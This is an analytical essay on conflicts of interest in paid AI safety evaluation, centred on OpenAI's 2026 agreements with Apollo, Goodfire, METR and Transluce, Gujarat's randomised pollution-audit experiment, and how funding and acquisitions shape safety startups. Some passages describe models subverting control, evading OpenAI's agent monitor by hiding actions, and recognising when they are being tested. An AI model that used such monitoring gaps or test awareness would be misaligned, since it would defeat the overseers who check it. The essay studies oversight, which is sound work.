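A company can check a paying developer honestly, but it has a financial reason to be lenient, and outsiders struggle to tell whether it was. Eight of Apollo's first ten pre-release evaluations were for OpenAI. If OpenAI had stopped ordering them, Apollo would have lost most of that work, and only a few other developers could have replaced OpenAI as a customer.

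An assessor gains by softening a critical report when

p × V > q × R

V is the profit the assessor expects from the developer's future orders, and p is how much a harsh report raises the chance of losing them. R is what the assessor would lose if outsiders learned that it had softened the report, and q is the chance that they would. Suppose V is $5 million and p is 20%. A harsh report then costs the assessor $1 million on average. If R is $20 million and q is 2%, softening the report costs $400,000 on average, so the assessor is better off financially if it softens. If q is 10%, softening costs $2 million on average, and the assessor is better off if it doesn't.

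The numbers are invented, but conditions in AI safety favour softening. An assessor with few possible customers depends heavily on each one, so V is large. Contracts keep much of the work confidential, and a mistake may never be discovered, so q is small. A tester who misses a model's hidden aims may hear nothing about it for years, whereas an accountant who approves false books is in trouble when the company goes bankrupt.

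An assessor can soften an assessment without faking a result, by agreeing to a narrower question, picking a milder test or describing a worrying finding in weaker terms. Each of these may seem reasonable at the time. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades developers on their safety practices, complained that the developers' outside reviewers were not truly "independent".

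Apollo Research's published work does not look soft. Anthropic brought Apollo back to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6 even after its harsh findings on Claude Opus 4, and Apollo then declined to give a verdict. Apollo may therefore be less likely to soften or withhold findings than a cynic would guess. Still, outsiders see only its published findings, which are weak evidence about anything it left out.

A nonprofit faces the same temptation if it depends on a developer for access. METR can't test an unreleased OpenAI model unless OpenAI shares it, so a harsh report puts its future work at risk even if OpenAI pays it nothing. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, just as a paid company would have. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepts free access to models and computing. If a developer cuts off a nonprofit,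 its donors still pay salaries, while a startup loses revenue as well as access and has to explain the loss to its investors.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November 2026

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with two companies, Apollo and Goodfire, and two nonprofits, METR and Transluce. The agreements allow a comparison of the terms one developer gave to companies and to nonprofits.

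OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement that summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the system that watches OpenAI's agents, from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The researchers could not disclose what it removed.

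Apollo got better publication terms in November. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to defeat the methods that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. OpenAI's post, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length, turns this into four claims that Apollo will assess in two stages:

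- training did not give models a reason to subvert control;
- strong tests and red-teaming do not bring subversion out;
- models have not tried it while OpenAI's staff used them internally;
- a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can examine only the claims, models and time periods that it and OpenAI agree on. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI will supply code, datasets, the results of reinforcement learning runs and, where available, the models' reasoning and rewards. Apollo may also put its own questions to versions of a model saved partway through training. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, threatens security or would expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely for being unfavourable.

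Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects what readers can check. Apollo calls this right to discuss its own limits "meta-transparency".

The rule on conversations is tighter. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in June, Apollo has no log to prove it, and OpenAI declines to confirm it. Apollo could presumably report that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and that this weakened Apollo's conclusions about monitoring, but not what the engineer said. Readers would know that something was missing but not how serious it was.

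The published terms for all four organisations compare as follows:

| | Apollo (company) | Goodfire (company) | METR (nonprofit) | Transluce (nonprofit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models subvert control, and would safeguards notice? | What is going wrong in training runs, and how can OpenAI fix it? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? |
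| Length | Four months, six people | None announced | None announced | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety documents |
| OpenAI staff | Approved contacts; Apollo may suggest others | Works with OpenAI's researchers | None mentioned | Approved researchers |
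| Publication | Two reports, with a right to explain redactions | Some findings as work proceeds | Findings after redaction | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Fee | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

The largest gap is information about fees. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, but a reader can't tell how much Apollo or Goodfire would lose if OpenAI didn't renew.

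### Did legal form make a difference?

The terms differed between the two companies and between the nonprofits. Apollo got the longest announced stay and the clearest right to describe its limits. Goodfire's terms are the vaguest, and Mother Jones points out that nobody has explained what "deep access" covers. METR may set its own priorities within the chosen training run. Transluce has the shortest stay and the strictest rule on publication.

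What OpenAI wanted from each group explains the terms better. Goodfire is working mainly for OpenAI's researchers, while Apollo and METR are testing whether OpenAI's models are as safe as it believes. Those tests are of little use to outsiders unless they can read the results. OpenAI said the assessments would complement its safety cases, the documents in which a developer argues that a system is safe enough to use.

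Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can approve individual team members in many cases and sets different terms for each group, and argues that a truly independent investigation would allow neither. The magazine isn't a neutral critic, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its description of the terms largely matches what OpenAI and the assessors published.

METR's experience is the best evidence that a developer can have power over an assessor without paying it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three investigations of a developer. The first would analyse its internal incidents, including whether training might be hiding evidence of worse misalignment. The second would assess whether its internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and the third would measure how much AI is speeding up its research. OpenAI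 agreed to a study of one training run, and admitted in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's alignment proposal. METR accepted anyway. A nonprofit that wants to examine OpenAI's models has little choice, because only OpenAI can give it access.

Four agreements are too few to settle the question. Apollo could publish more under its November deal than two nonprofits, METR and Redwood, could under the summer pilot, but this may be because Apollo negotiated at a better time, not because it is a company. METR and Redwood had said they expected more openness in later evaluations, and the months between the two deals brought bad publicity and a public pledge from Sam Altman.

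### The retreat from employee-like access

Apollo wanted the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised outside evaluators in September. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published later that month, argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, since the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. While only the developer's staff are using a misaligned model, it could also sabotage its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which testing the model alone cannot check. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

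Apollo Research followed this on 30 September with *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, whose central idea is that evaluators should assess specific claims by the developer and report the results publicly. The November agreement follows that pattern, with four claims and two reports, but gives evaluators less than the employee-level access Apollo had called for.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups assessing OpenAI seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read its internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so that employee couldn't report a problem to Apollo without OpenAI knowing. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, called METR's assignment extremely narrow, though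 he thought the four projects were reasonable collaborations as a first step. According to thezvi, no assessor will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made the sharpest objections. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack, wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors have employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and that OpenAI was quietly withdrawing Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni, also dismissed, said he had watched auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why they were having these conversations after Altman's promise.

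According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed the three for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Former employees may resent the company that dismissed them, and outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, other employees now have reason to be careful about helping the new assessors.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors may ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI's point about standards is fair, but Altman's promise didn't need an industry standard, because OpenAI already knows what its own employees can see.

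Developers have a legitimate reason to limit evaluators' access. CNA notes that they worry about evaluators carrying their secrets to rivals. Apollo has also tested models for Anthropic and Meta, and Anthropic owns a small stake in Goodfire. An assessor with many customers is more independent because it can risk annoying any one of them, but each customer then has more reason to withhold valuable secrets from it.

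Even a fully independent assessor needs time. One person spending 30 seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face attack would need roughly 73 working days to read them all. The three investigators who went to OpenAI had at most 18 working days between them. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Apollo's longer stay is a real improvement.

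Within three weeks, Apollo was publicly complaining about OpenAI, its customer. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence a decision during talks. According to Elbadil's Arabic-language report *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), an OpenAI employee known as roon argued that the "one part" was the entire training run of a frontier model.

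The two sides may be describing the same offer. A whole training run is a lot of material, and it could be enough to test Apollo's first claim, that training doesn't reward subversion, at least for that model. It can't show what models did when OpenAI's staff used them internally. If Chen means only the first of the two stages, OpenAI could still provide the rest later. But Meinke said that OpenAI had interpreted the "full scope" of the assessment this way. Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, calling the access insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess. The talks were still under way on 5 December.

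This quarrel is evidence that a paid assessor can stand up to a developer, though Apollo's right to discuss its limits probably made it easier. Apollo also had some leverage, because OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight and pointed to outside assessors as an alternative, Faisal writes, so it would be embarrassed if one walked out. However, Apollo was complaining about access, and staying silent about that would have damaged its own work. In this pilot, it has not yet faced the harder test of publishing a finding that could delay one of OpenAI's models.

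### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

The best evidence on whether the way auditors are paid changes what they report comes from pollution control in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The state already required certain plants to have a private audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as an AI developer does.

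The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system, while the other 240 carried on as before. Under the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate technical team repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended partly on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones.

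Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the worst polluters cut most.

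Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully when the central pool paid them and a plant had not chosen them, so the new system didn't just attract more honest people. This undercuts the argument that an AI safety assessor is independent because its staff care about the mission. Apollo's mission directors, for instance, don't change who chooses the assessor.

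The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Random assignment and central payment removed the plant's power to reward a friendly auditor, so p in the earlier inequality fell to almost nothing. The repeat measurements raised q by making a false report risky.

### What carries over to AI

Two competent people measuring a chimney's emissions with the same instrument should get similar readings, so the second can expose a false report by the first. Nobody has a comparable instrument for scheming. A second assessor could repeat Apollo's tests on the same version of a model and compare how often it deceives people, which would expose careless or invented results. But if the model recognised that it was being tested both times, both assessors would reach the same wrong conclusion.

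Random assignment also works better with many assessors. With four developers and three assessors able to look for scheming, each assessor would audit each developer about a third of the time, so it would still have a reason to stay on good terms with all of them. It would help a lot that a developer couldn't reject a critic, but the developer could still make the critic's next audit unpleasant. The assessors also use different methods, so randomly assigning an interpretability company to do an evaluator's job could make the audit worse.

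The biggest difference between auditing pollution and assessing AI is access. A pollution auditor needs a day at the chimney, while an AI assessor may need months of cooperation from a developer that decides which records and people it sees. Paying Apollo from a central fund wouldn't have given it more of OpenAI's training records in December. That would take a contract with clear terms or a law with penalties for refusing access.

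Gujarat's audit reports also went to a regulator that could punish plants, including by shutting them down, which is probably why honest audits reduced pollution. AI developers face much weaker consequences for a bad report, and even the Illinois audit law lets them choose their own auditor. A more truthful report on OpenAI might therefore change less than one on a dye factory did, unless customers or politicians acted on it.

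The finding about incentives should carry over most easily to AI assessment, since it concerns how people behave rather than how pollution is measured. Auditors in Gujarat had a measurable quantity, a clear legal limit and a regulator who read their reports, yet most of them still reported wrong results when the plant was paying. AI assessors work with vaguer measurements and no agreed limit, so they have more room to be lenient. On the other hand, they are few and well known, and have more reputation to lose than an obscure pollution auditor.

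### Pooled payment and assignment by a third party

Under pooled payment, developers would pay into a fund that pays the assessors. A fairly small levy would be enough. If a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue paid 0.05% of it, the fund would get $10 million. At $500,000 per person-year, that would pay for 20 person-years of work, ten times what Apollo has planned at OpenAI.

The assumed cost per person is close to what AVERI, the audit institute, expects to spend. Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI was seeking $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year including its other costs. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of that by January 2026.

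If the developers ran the fund together, they could cut off funding to an assessor they all disliked. Donors would be more independent, but they can have interests too. AVERI's backers include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the investor Geoff Ralston and the AI Underwriting Company, and the last two would probably gain from a market in audits. AVERI has also taken donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives. A government could collect the levy by law, which is the cleanest arrangement in principle, provided that politicians don't use it to reward or punish particular companies.

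With or without a fund, a third party such as a public body could keep a list of qualified assessors, assign one to each developer, and change the assignments every few years. California's SB 813 will produce such a list, but developers will still decide whether to hire anyone on it. Because there are so few assessors, the body would probably have to match them to jobs by skill and choose at random only when two could do the same work. It could also send a second group to repeat a sample of the tests, as in Gujarat.

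Insurers could do some of this without a new law. According to Fortune, AVERI's Miles Brundage thinks insurers or investors could push developers to hire independent auditors. An insurer that has to pay for an accident wants an accurate report more than a flattering one. But policies cap the payout, so it would still care little about a rare catastrophe.

### Disclosure and publication rights

Disclosing fees and shareholdings is the easiest remedy, and a developer and its assessor could start at once. A useful disclosure would give the fee, the share of the assessor's revenue that comes from the developer, and any investment or takeover talks between them. For instance, readers of Goodfire's findings should know that OpenAI reportedly discussed buying the company. Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest, but it helps readers decide how much to trust the findings.

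It should also cover other work for the same customer. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year, and American law has since barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

Safety startups have no rule against assessing systems they help to fix. Goodfire is helping to fix the models it assesses. Apollo has tested OpenAI's automatic reviewer for coding agents and is helping to repair it. Apollo's new assignment includes checking whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice subversion. If the reviewer is one of those safeguards, Apollo will be judging something it helped to repair. A ban on doing both jobs would hurt a field this small, because the people who can find a fault are often the ones best able to fix it. Separate teams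 for assessment and repair, and a published list of past work, would be a reasonable start.

Publication rights matter most when the developer controls the evidence. If an assessor can't reveal that the developer removed something, a report missing its worst evidence looks the same as a clean one. Unlike the summer pilot, the November agreement lets Apollo tell readers that evidence is missing and how much that weakens its conclusions.

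A stronger contract would also set a deadline for redactions, so that the developer could not delay an awkward report until after a model's release. It could let a third person, bound to secrecy, read both versions and say publicly whether the removals were justified. The developer would keep its trade secrets, and the assessor wouldn't have to choose between accepting a bad redaction and losing the customer. These terms don't require a fund or a regulator. OpenAI could add them to the follow-on agreement it is planning with Transluce for early 2027.

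## What happens to the research when the company must grow or is sold?

Customers influence both what a safety company studies and what it can publish. The November agreement limits what Apollo may reveal about OpenAI, but it covers subversion, which is close to the field's original concerns. Many other questions in AI safety have no customer, and a company that has to grow may drop them. If the company is sold, the new owner decides which research continues.

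### Which problems have a buyer

Customers mostly pay to prevent failures that would soon cost them money or embarrass them.

| Problem | Who pays for work on it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that leak data or delete files | Businesses | White Circle's monitor |
| Cheating during training | Developers | Goodfire's work at OpenAI |
| Models that could help with cyberattacks | Developers | Irregular's simulated attacks |
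| Scheming | A few developers, and donors | Apollo's tests |
| Theory of how advanced agents would behave | Mostly donors | Work at nonprofits and universities |
| Laws and public oversight | Mostly donors | Apollo's governance research |
| Public warnings about customers' models | No customer | Testimony to politicians |

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, accepts much of this. In *The case for AGI safety products* he writes that market feedback would harm some safety research, because an organisation whose topic has no business case will drift towards one that does. He puts almost all theory in this group, including agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and pursue goals. He thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Alignment Research Center, two nonprofits known for theory, should probably not become companies.

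He says nearly the same about governance. Experts can sell advice to companies and governments, but he thinks it's too hard to turn that advice into a product. Other research could make a little money, though never enough to interest investors. He would leave that research to nonprofits, small consultancies or a loss-making team inside a larger organisation.

### Hobbhahn's test for the rest

Hobbhahn's argument for companies applies to the remaining work. To count as what he calls an AGI safety product, a tool must make money and speed up safety work more than it speeds up AI in general. There must also be a clear reason to expect it to help with far more capable systems, and improving it for customers must improve safety at the frontier. His examples include Goodfire, Irregular, Gray Swan, AIUC and Apollo's own monitoring.

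His argument depends on two kinds of transfer, one of which is from today's systems to later ones. He expects the first AI able to automate AI research to be a scaled-up version of current models, with some breakthroughs in memory and in learning on the job. If he's right, developers could adapt today's evaluation and monitoring tools instead of starting again. Even if a model's written reasoning becomes unreadable, its agents will probably keep acting through code and English for longer, and a monitor can read both. He says anyone who expects today's safety work to carry over poorly should reject his argument.

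The other kind of transfer is from work on customers' problems to work on the dangers that safety researchers worry about. Stopping a chatbot from leaking company secrets is a different job from catching a model that schemes. Hobbhahn thinks the two kinds of work overlap when both need the same missing method, such as a reliable way to read a model's internals, or when solving one problem also helps with the other. For instance, limiting which files an intruder can open also limits what a misaligned agent can do.

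He compares this with solar power, where the work passed from universities to companies as the need shifted from scientific discoveries to large-scale manufacturing. But while customers can measure the electricity from a solar panel, they can't tell whether a monitor would catch a scheming model, so their complaints will do little to make monitors better at catching one.

Rare failures make this worse. Suppose a business runs 120,000 agent sessions a year, and a serious kind of sabotage happens once in 10 million sessions. The business would see it about once in 83 years, so it has no reason to pay more for a monitor that catches it. A monitoring company with 200 such customers would handle 24 million sessions a year, including two or three with the sabotage, and could learn about a danger that none of its customers would notice on their own. This supports Hobbhahn's point that products give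 safety researchers real-world data they could hardly get otherwise, although no customer would pay the company to look for such rare failures.

Such cases would also be difficult to publish, because, as a commenter on Hobbhahn's post who was also thinking of building monitors pointed out, real examples of misbehaviour may contain a customer's private code. The commenter proposed a simpler test, which asks whether the team that makes models more capable, at a developer that cares about safety only as far as it makes money, could have built the same product. Watcher does badly on this test, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both built automatic reviewers for their own coding agents. Someone, apparently Hobbhahn, conceded in reply that good monitors make AI more useful to businesses, but argued that they were unlikely to push the frontier, where hundreds of the developers' employees already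 work full time.

Hobbhahn's main worry is that a company will get "pulled sideways". Developers who buy a firm's safety tests may also want capability tests and reinforcement learning environments, which pay better. A firm with a good monitor may discover that it also measures capability and sell it for that. Or there may be too few developers to support the company, so it turns to ordinary businesses whose problems have little to do with advanced AI. Goodfire and Apollo both have strong reasons to turn to ordinary businesses, since Goodfire has a $1.25 billion valuation to justify and Apollo has built a product for any company with coding agents.

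Another commenter was less worried, arguing that successful startups usually change their product at least once, so a company could sell something less relevant to safety, then return to safety work a year later with more capital and a larger team. But its investors would want the second product to sell too.

The best argument for taking investors' money may be the cost of computing. Hobbhahn expected it to be possible to spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027. The upper figure is about 90% of all the grants tallied for 2024. He thinks donors should fund projects that mainly produce research, and investors should fund those with a clear business case.

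### Before and after the money

If the market discourages theory and public warnings, Apollo and Goodfire should have produced less of both after raising money. Their record since then is mixed, and Apollo's covers less than a year.

Apollo gave up a line of basic research while it was still a nonprofit, and Goodfire, a venture-funded company, paid for it to continue. Apollo had planned from the start to combine behavioural tests with interpretability, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features inside models, lists one of Apollo's methods for training sparse autoencoders. Apollo's researchers also began work on parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. Several of them moved to Goodfire in 2025 and continued that work there, and have since applied a newer version of the method to a small language model.

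Since Apollo became a company, its main research questions have included whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. No business would buy the answers. On 30 September 2026, Apollo published a post about Hobbhahn's testimony to the US Senate, in which he warned about the kind of system Apollo's customers make. He said that tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse and proposed four steps to take before models learn to hide deception.

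This is weak evidence against the objection. Donors still support Apollo's governance work and part of its research, so its behaviour may show what grants can pay for inside a company. The warning also suits Apollo's business, since politicians who worry about scheming may require tests for it. A warning that lost Apollo a customer would be stronger evidence.

Goodfire's description of itself has changed more. In 2024 one of its aims was to mitigate catastrophic risks. In March 2025 its mission was to understand and design superintelligent AI. By May 2026 it described its mission as building the next generation of safe and powerful AI, by understanding it as well as scaling it up. Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), whose headline understates the $150 million round, groups the company with the "neolabs", startups that look for new ways to train models.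 Goodfire's customers and investors wanted better models, and the company has moved from inspecting other people's models to helping make them.

The subjects of Goodfire's announcements also changed. In December 2024, four months before its Series A, the company published a statement on safety that described using its tools for audits and red-teaming. In the five months after the round, it announced partnerships in materials science and genomic medicine. But titles and mission statements are weak evidence of what researchers work on, and the papers show a different pattern.

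Goodfire listed five papers between mid-May and mid-June 2026, after raising all of its $207 million. It classed three as fundamental research, including one on why larger models learn more and one on whether sparse autoencoders can capture the geometry of a model's concepts. One of the two applied papers proposed a monitor for test awareness, the problem that makes Apollo's clean results hard to interpret. Goodfire and the foundation Coefficient Giving have also helped support theoretical work in which researchers set the weights of a small network by hand to check a mathematical account of how networks pack many computations into few neurons.

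Investors' money has therefore paid for some theory, at least while Goodfire has plenty of cash. It will be easier to judge whether this will last when the company has to show revenue that fits its valuation, or when it next needs to raise money.

### What the companies publish and what they keep

Goodfire at first published its research in enough detail that a competitor could have learned a lot from it. Its September 2024 paper on Meta's Llama 3, *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, came with a free demonstration and described the equations, the training data and what had gone wrong. Training on more varied text produced more varied features, but far more of them never activated. Steering some features had little or no effect, while steering very similar-looking ones worked reliably.

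Goodfire held back a large share of the harmful features it found, but offered them to safety researchers on request. In January 2025, it released its autoencoders for two Llama models (Balsam, McGrath and colleagues, *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). It later released autoencoders for R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and described them in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* as the first public autoencoders for any true reasoning model.

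By 2026 Goodfire was still publishing papers but selling its tools. In February it retired its public demo and the accompanying API. Silico, a paid agent, replaced them as the main product, and in May Goodfire used *SOC 2 Type II* to tell anyone who wanted the platform to contact the company. It published so many papers that the host of The Cognitive Revolution said he could no longer go through them one by one with Dan Balsam.

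This is an ordinary way to run a software company, and sparse autoencoders had worked less well than hoped, so Goodfire may have retired the demonstration because few people needed it. The change still matters to outsiders, because in early 2025 a graduate student could download Goodfire's autoencoders and check its claims. The student can now read about Silico's methods but needs a subscription to use the same tools.

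Goodfire also learns things that belong to its customers. Its findings at OpenAI, for example, will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. As Goodfire does more of its work inside customers' systems, a larger share of what it learns will probably stay with those customers.

Apollo differs because it already kept risky work private when it was a nonprofit. It has published a research agenda on monitoring and plans more papers, but it launched Watcher without giving error rates. Danger is sometimes a good reason to keep a result secret, but a company can also cite danger when it wants to keep the result from competitors, and outsiders can seldom tell which reason applied.

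### Four companies that sold

Between 2024 and 2026, larger companies bought at least four startups that tested or protected AI models. All four were mainly AI security companies, so they are an imperfect guide to what would happen to Goodfire or Apollo.

| Company | What it sold | Buyer | Announced | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Tests and filters for AI models | Cisco | August 2024 | Not announced |
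| Protect AI | Security scans of AI models and the software around them | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | Not announced |
| Lakera | Protection against prompt injection | Check Point | September 2025 | Not announced |
| Promptfoo | Automated attacks on AI applications | OpenAI | March 2026 | Not announced |

OpenAI didn't disclose what it paid for Promptfoo (SiliconANGLE, 2026). PitchBook, a database of private companies, had valued the startup at $119 million after a $22 million round the year before, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026).

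Robust Intelligence's research continued at Cisco, with more emphasis on security. Cisco used the startup's technology in AI Defense, a business product announced in January 2025. That month, Cisco's researchers and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests on DeepSeek's R1 and reported that it refused none of them. Robust Intelligence's researchers also formed the core of a new Cisco group, Foundation AI, which released a language model for cybersecurity that anyone could download. Being part of a large company did not stop them publishing, and Cisco had little to lose from embarrassing a company with a leading general model because it doesn't sell one itself.

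Lakera's research also continued after the sale, at least at first. In October 2025 Lakera, Check Point and Britain's AI Security Institute released an open test of how well the models inside AI agents resist attack. They built it from attacks by players of Gandalf, Lakera's online game in which people try to trick a model into revealing a password. Most of this work must have been done before Check Point bought the company, so the release is weak evidence of what Check Point will fund later.

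OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is the most awkward of the four, because OpenAI competes with other developers whose models Promptfoo tests. Webster and D'Angelo report in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the company had 23 people, and that more than 350,000 developers had used its tool, with 130,000 using it each month. They promise to keep it open source and to keep supporting models from many providers. OpenAI (2026) also promises to continue the open-source project, but it plans to build the technology into Frontier, its own platform for creating and running agents.

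Anyone can copy the existing code, so OpenAI could not take it away from people who use rivals' models. But it could, without breaking a promise, put its best engineers on the version inside Frontier and let the open one fall behind. A useful sign will be whether the open tool supports new models from Anthropic and Google as quickly as it supports OpenAI's.

These cases suggest that the effect on the research depends more on the buyer's business than on the sale itself. A security vendor can let its researchers criticise any developer's model, but has little reason to pay for work on scheming. A developer has reason to study scheming, but may want to keep the results private.

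### OpenAI's reported offer for Goodfire

A sale of Goodfire could have been a much larger test of this. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site summarising The Information, a senior OpenAI executive proposed in the summer 2026 talks either buying the company for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial arrangement. The account relies on unnamed sources, so the price and the reasons for the outcome are less certain than the November agreement that followed.

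Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata claimed that most neurons have one main function, so OpenAI may have been willing to pay billions partly for an idea that many interpretability researchers doubt.

Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its tools to several developers. Selling the company to one developer would have meant losing most of the others as customers, because the tools need access to a model's internals. Anthropic and Google would be unlikely to give that access to a subsidiary of OpenAI.

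The refusal was still a gamble. The Series B investors had paid $150 million for about 12% of Goodfire, and at $5 billion their shares would have been worth about $600 million, four times as much within months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an independent Goodfire ends up worth either $12.5 billion or $1 billion. Staying independent has the higher expected value only if the chance of the good outcome is above 35%:

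p × 12.5 + (1 − p) × 1 > 5, so p > 4 ÷ 11.5 ≈ 0.35

Goodfire's managers evidently thought those odds, or similar ones, were favourable. Their reported reason was about value, so the same reasoning might favour selling if OpenAI offered $15 billion next year. Staying independent also happens to be good for safety, since other developers can still hire Goodfire.

### Would PBC status stop a sale?

Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, and Salesforce Ventures' *AI Needs Interpretability* still described it as one in 2026. Most venture-funded American companies register in Delaware, so that state's law is the best guide to what the status means.

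Delaware requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The law doesn't say how much weight each gets. A director meets the duty by making an informed decision, without a personal conflict of interest, that at least some sensible person could approve. This standard is easy to meet. If OpenAI offered to buy Goodfire, the directors could accept and argue that Goodfire's researchers would understand advanced AI better with OpenAI's models and computers. They could also refuse and argue that the public gains more from an interpretability company that serves every developer.

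Very few people could challenge either decision. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a private company they must together own at least 2% of the shares. At Goodfire's February valuation, 2% was worth $25 million. Anthropic's $1 million in the Series A bought far less than 2%, because the whole round raised $50 million and bought only part of the company. Customers and the public cannot sue over the balance, and employees can only if they own enough shares. By contrast, a state attorney general can go to court over the misuse of a charity's assets.

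A PBC must also report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders unless its charter requires more. Shareholders can vote to drop PBC status. Delaware used to require a two-thirds majority, but since 2020 a simple majority has generally been enough.

PBC status does protect directors when they refuse a bid. The directors of an ordinary Delaware company that is selling control for cash generally have to seek the best price for shareholders. A PBC's directors can point to the public benefit and take a lower bid from a better owner, or turn down a high one with less fear of a lawsuit, although Delaware's courts have hardly tested this. So PBC status would have helped Goodfire's board refuse OpenAI only if its members already wanted to.

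A buyer can also acquire a company's staff and technology without buying the company. Inflection AI, which made a chatbot, was a PBC when Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff in March 2024, reportedly paying about $650 million, mostly to license its technology. Inflection survived with the same public purpose, but few of the people who had been pursuing it remained. Goodfire would be vulnerable to the same approach because interpretability depends on scarce researchers.

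Investors don't seem to find PBC status much of a burden. In the comments on Hobbhahn's post, a founder of the safety startup Fulcrum Research wrote that no investor he dealt with at the seed stage had cared that it was a PBC, and he thought the same was true of Theorem Labs, another startup. That may be because the status imposes so few obligations. Another commenter wondered why a founder would bother with it, since directors of ordinary companies can defend costly good deeds as good for business in the long term, and gave the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's as an example.

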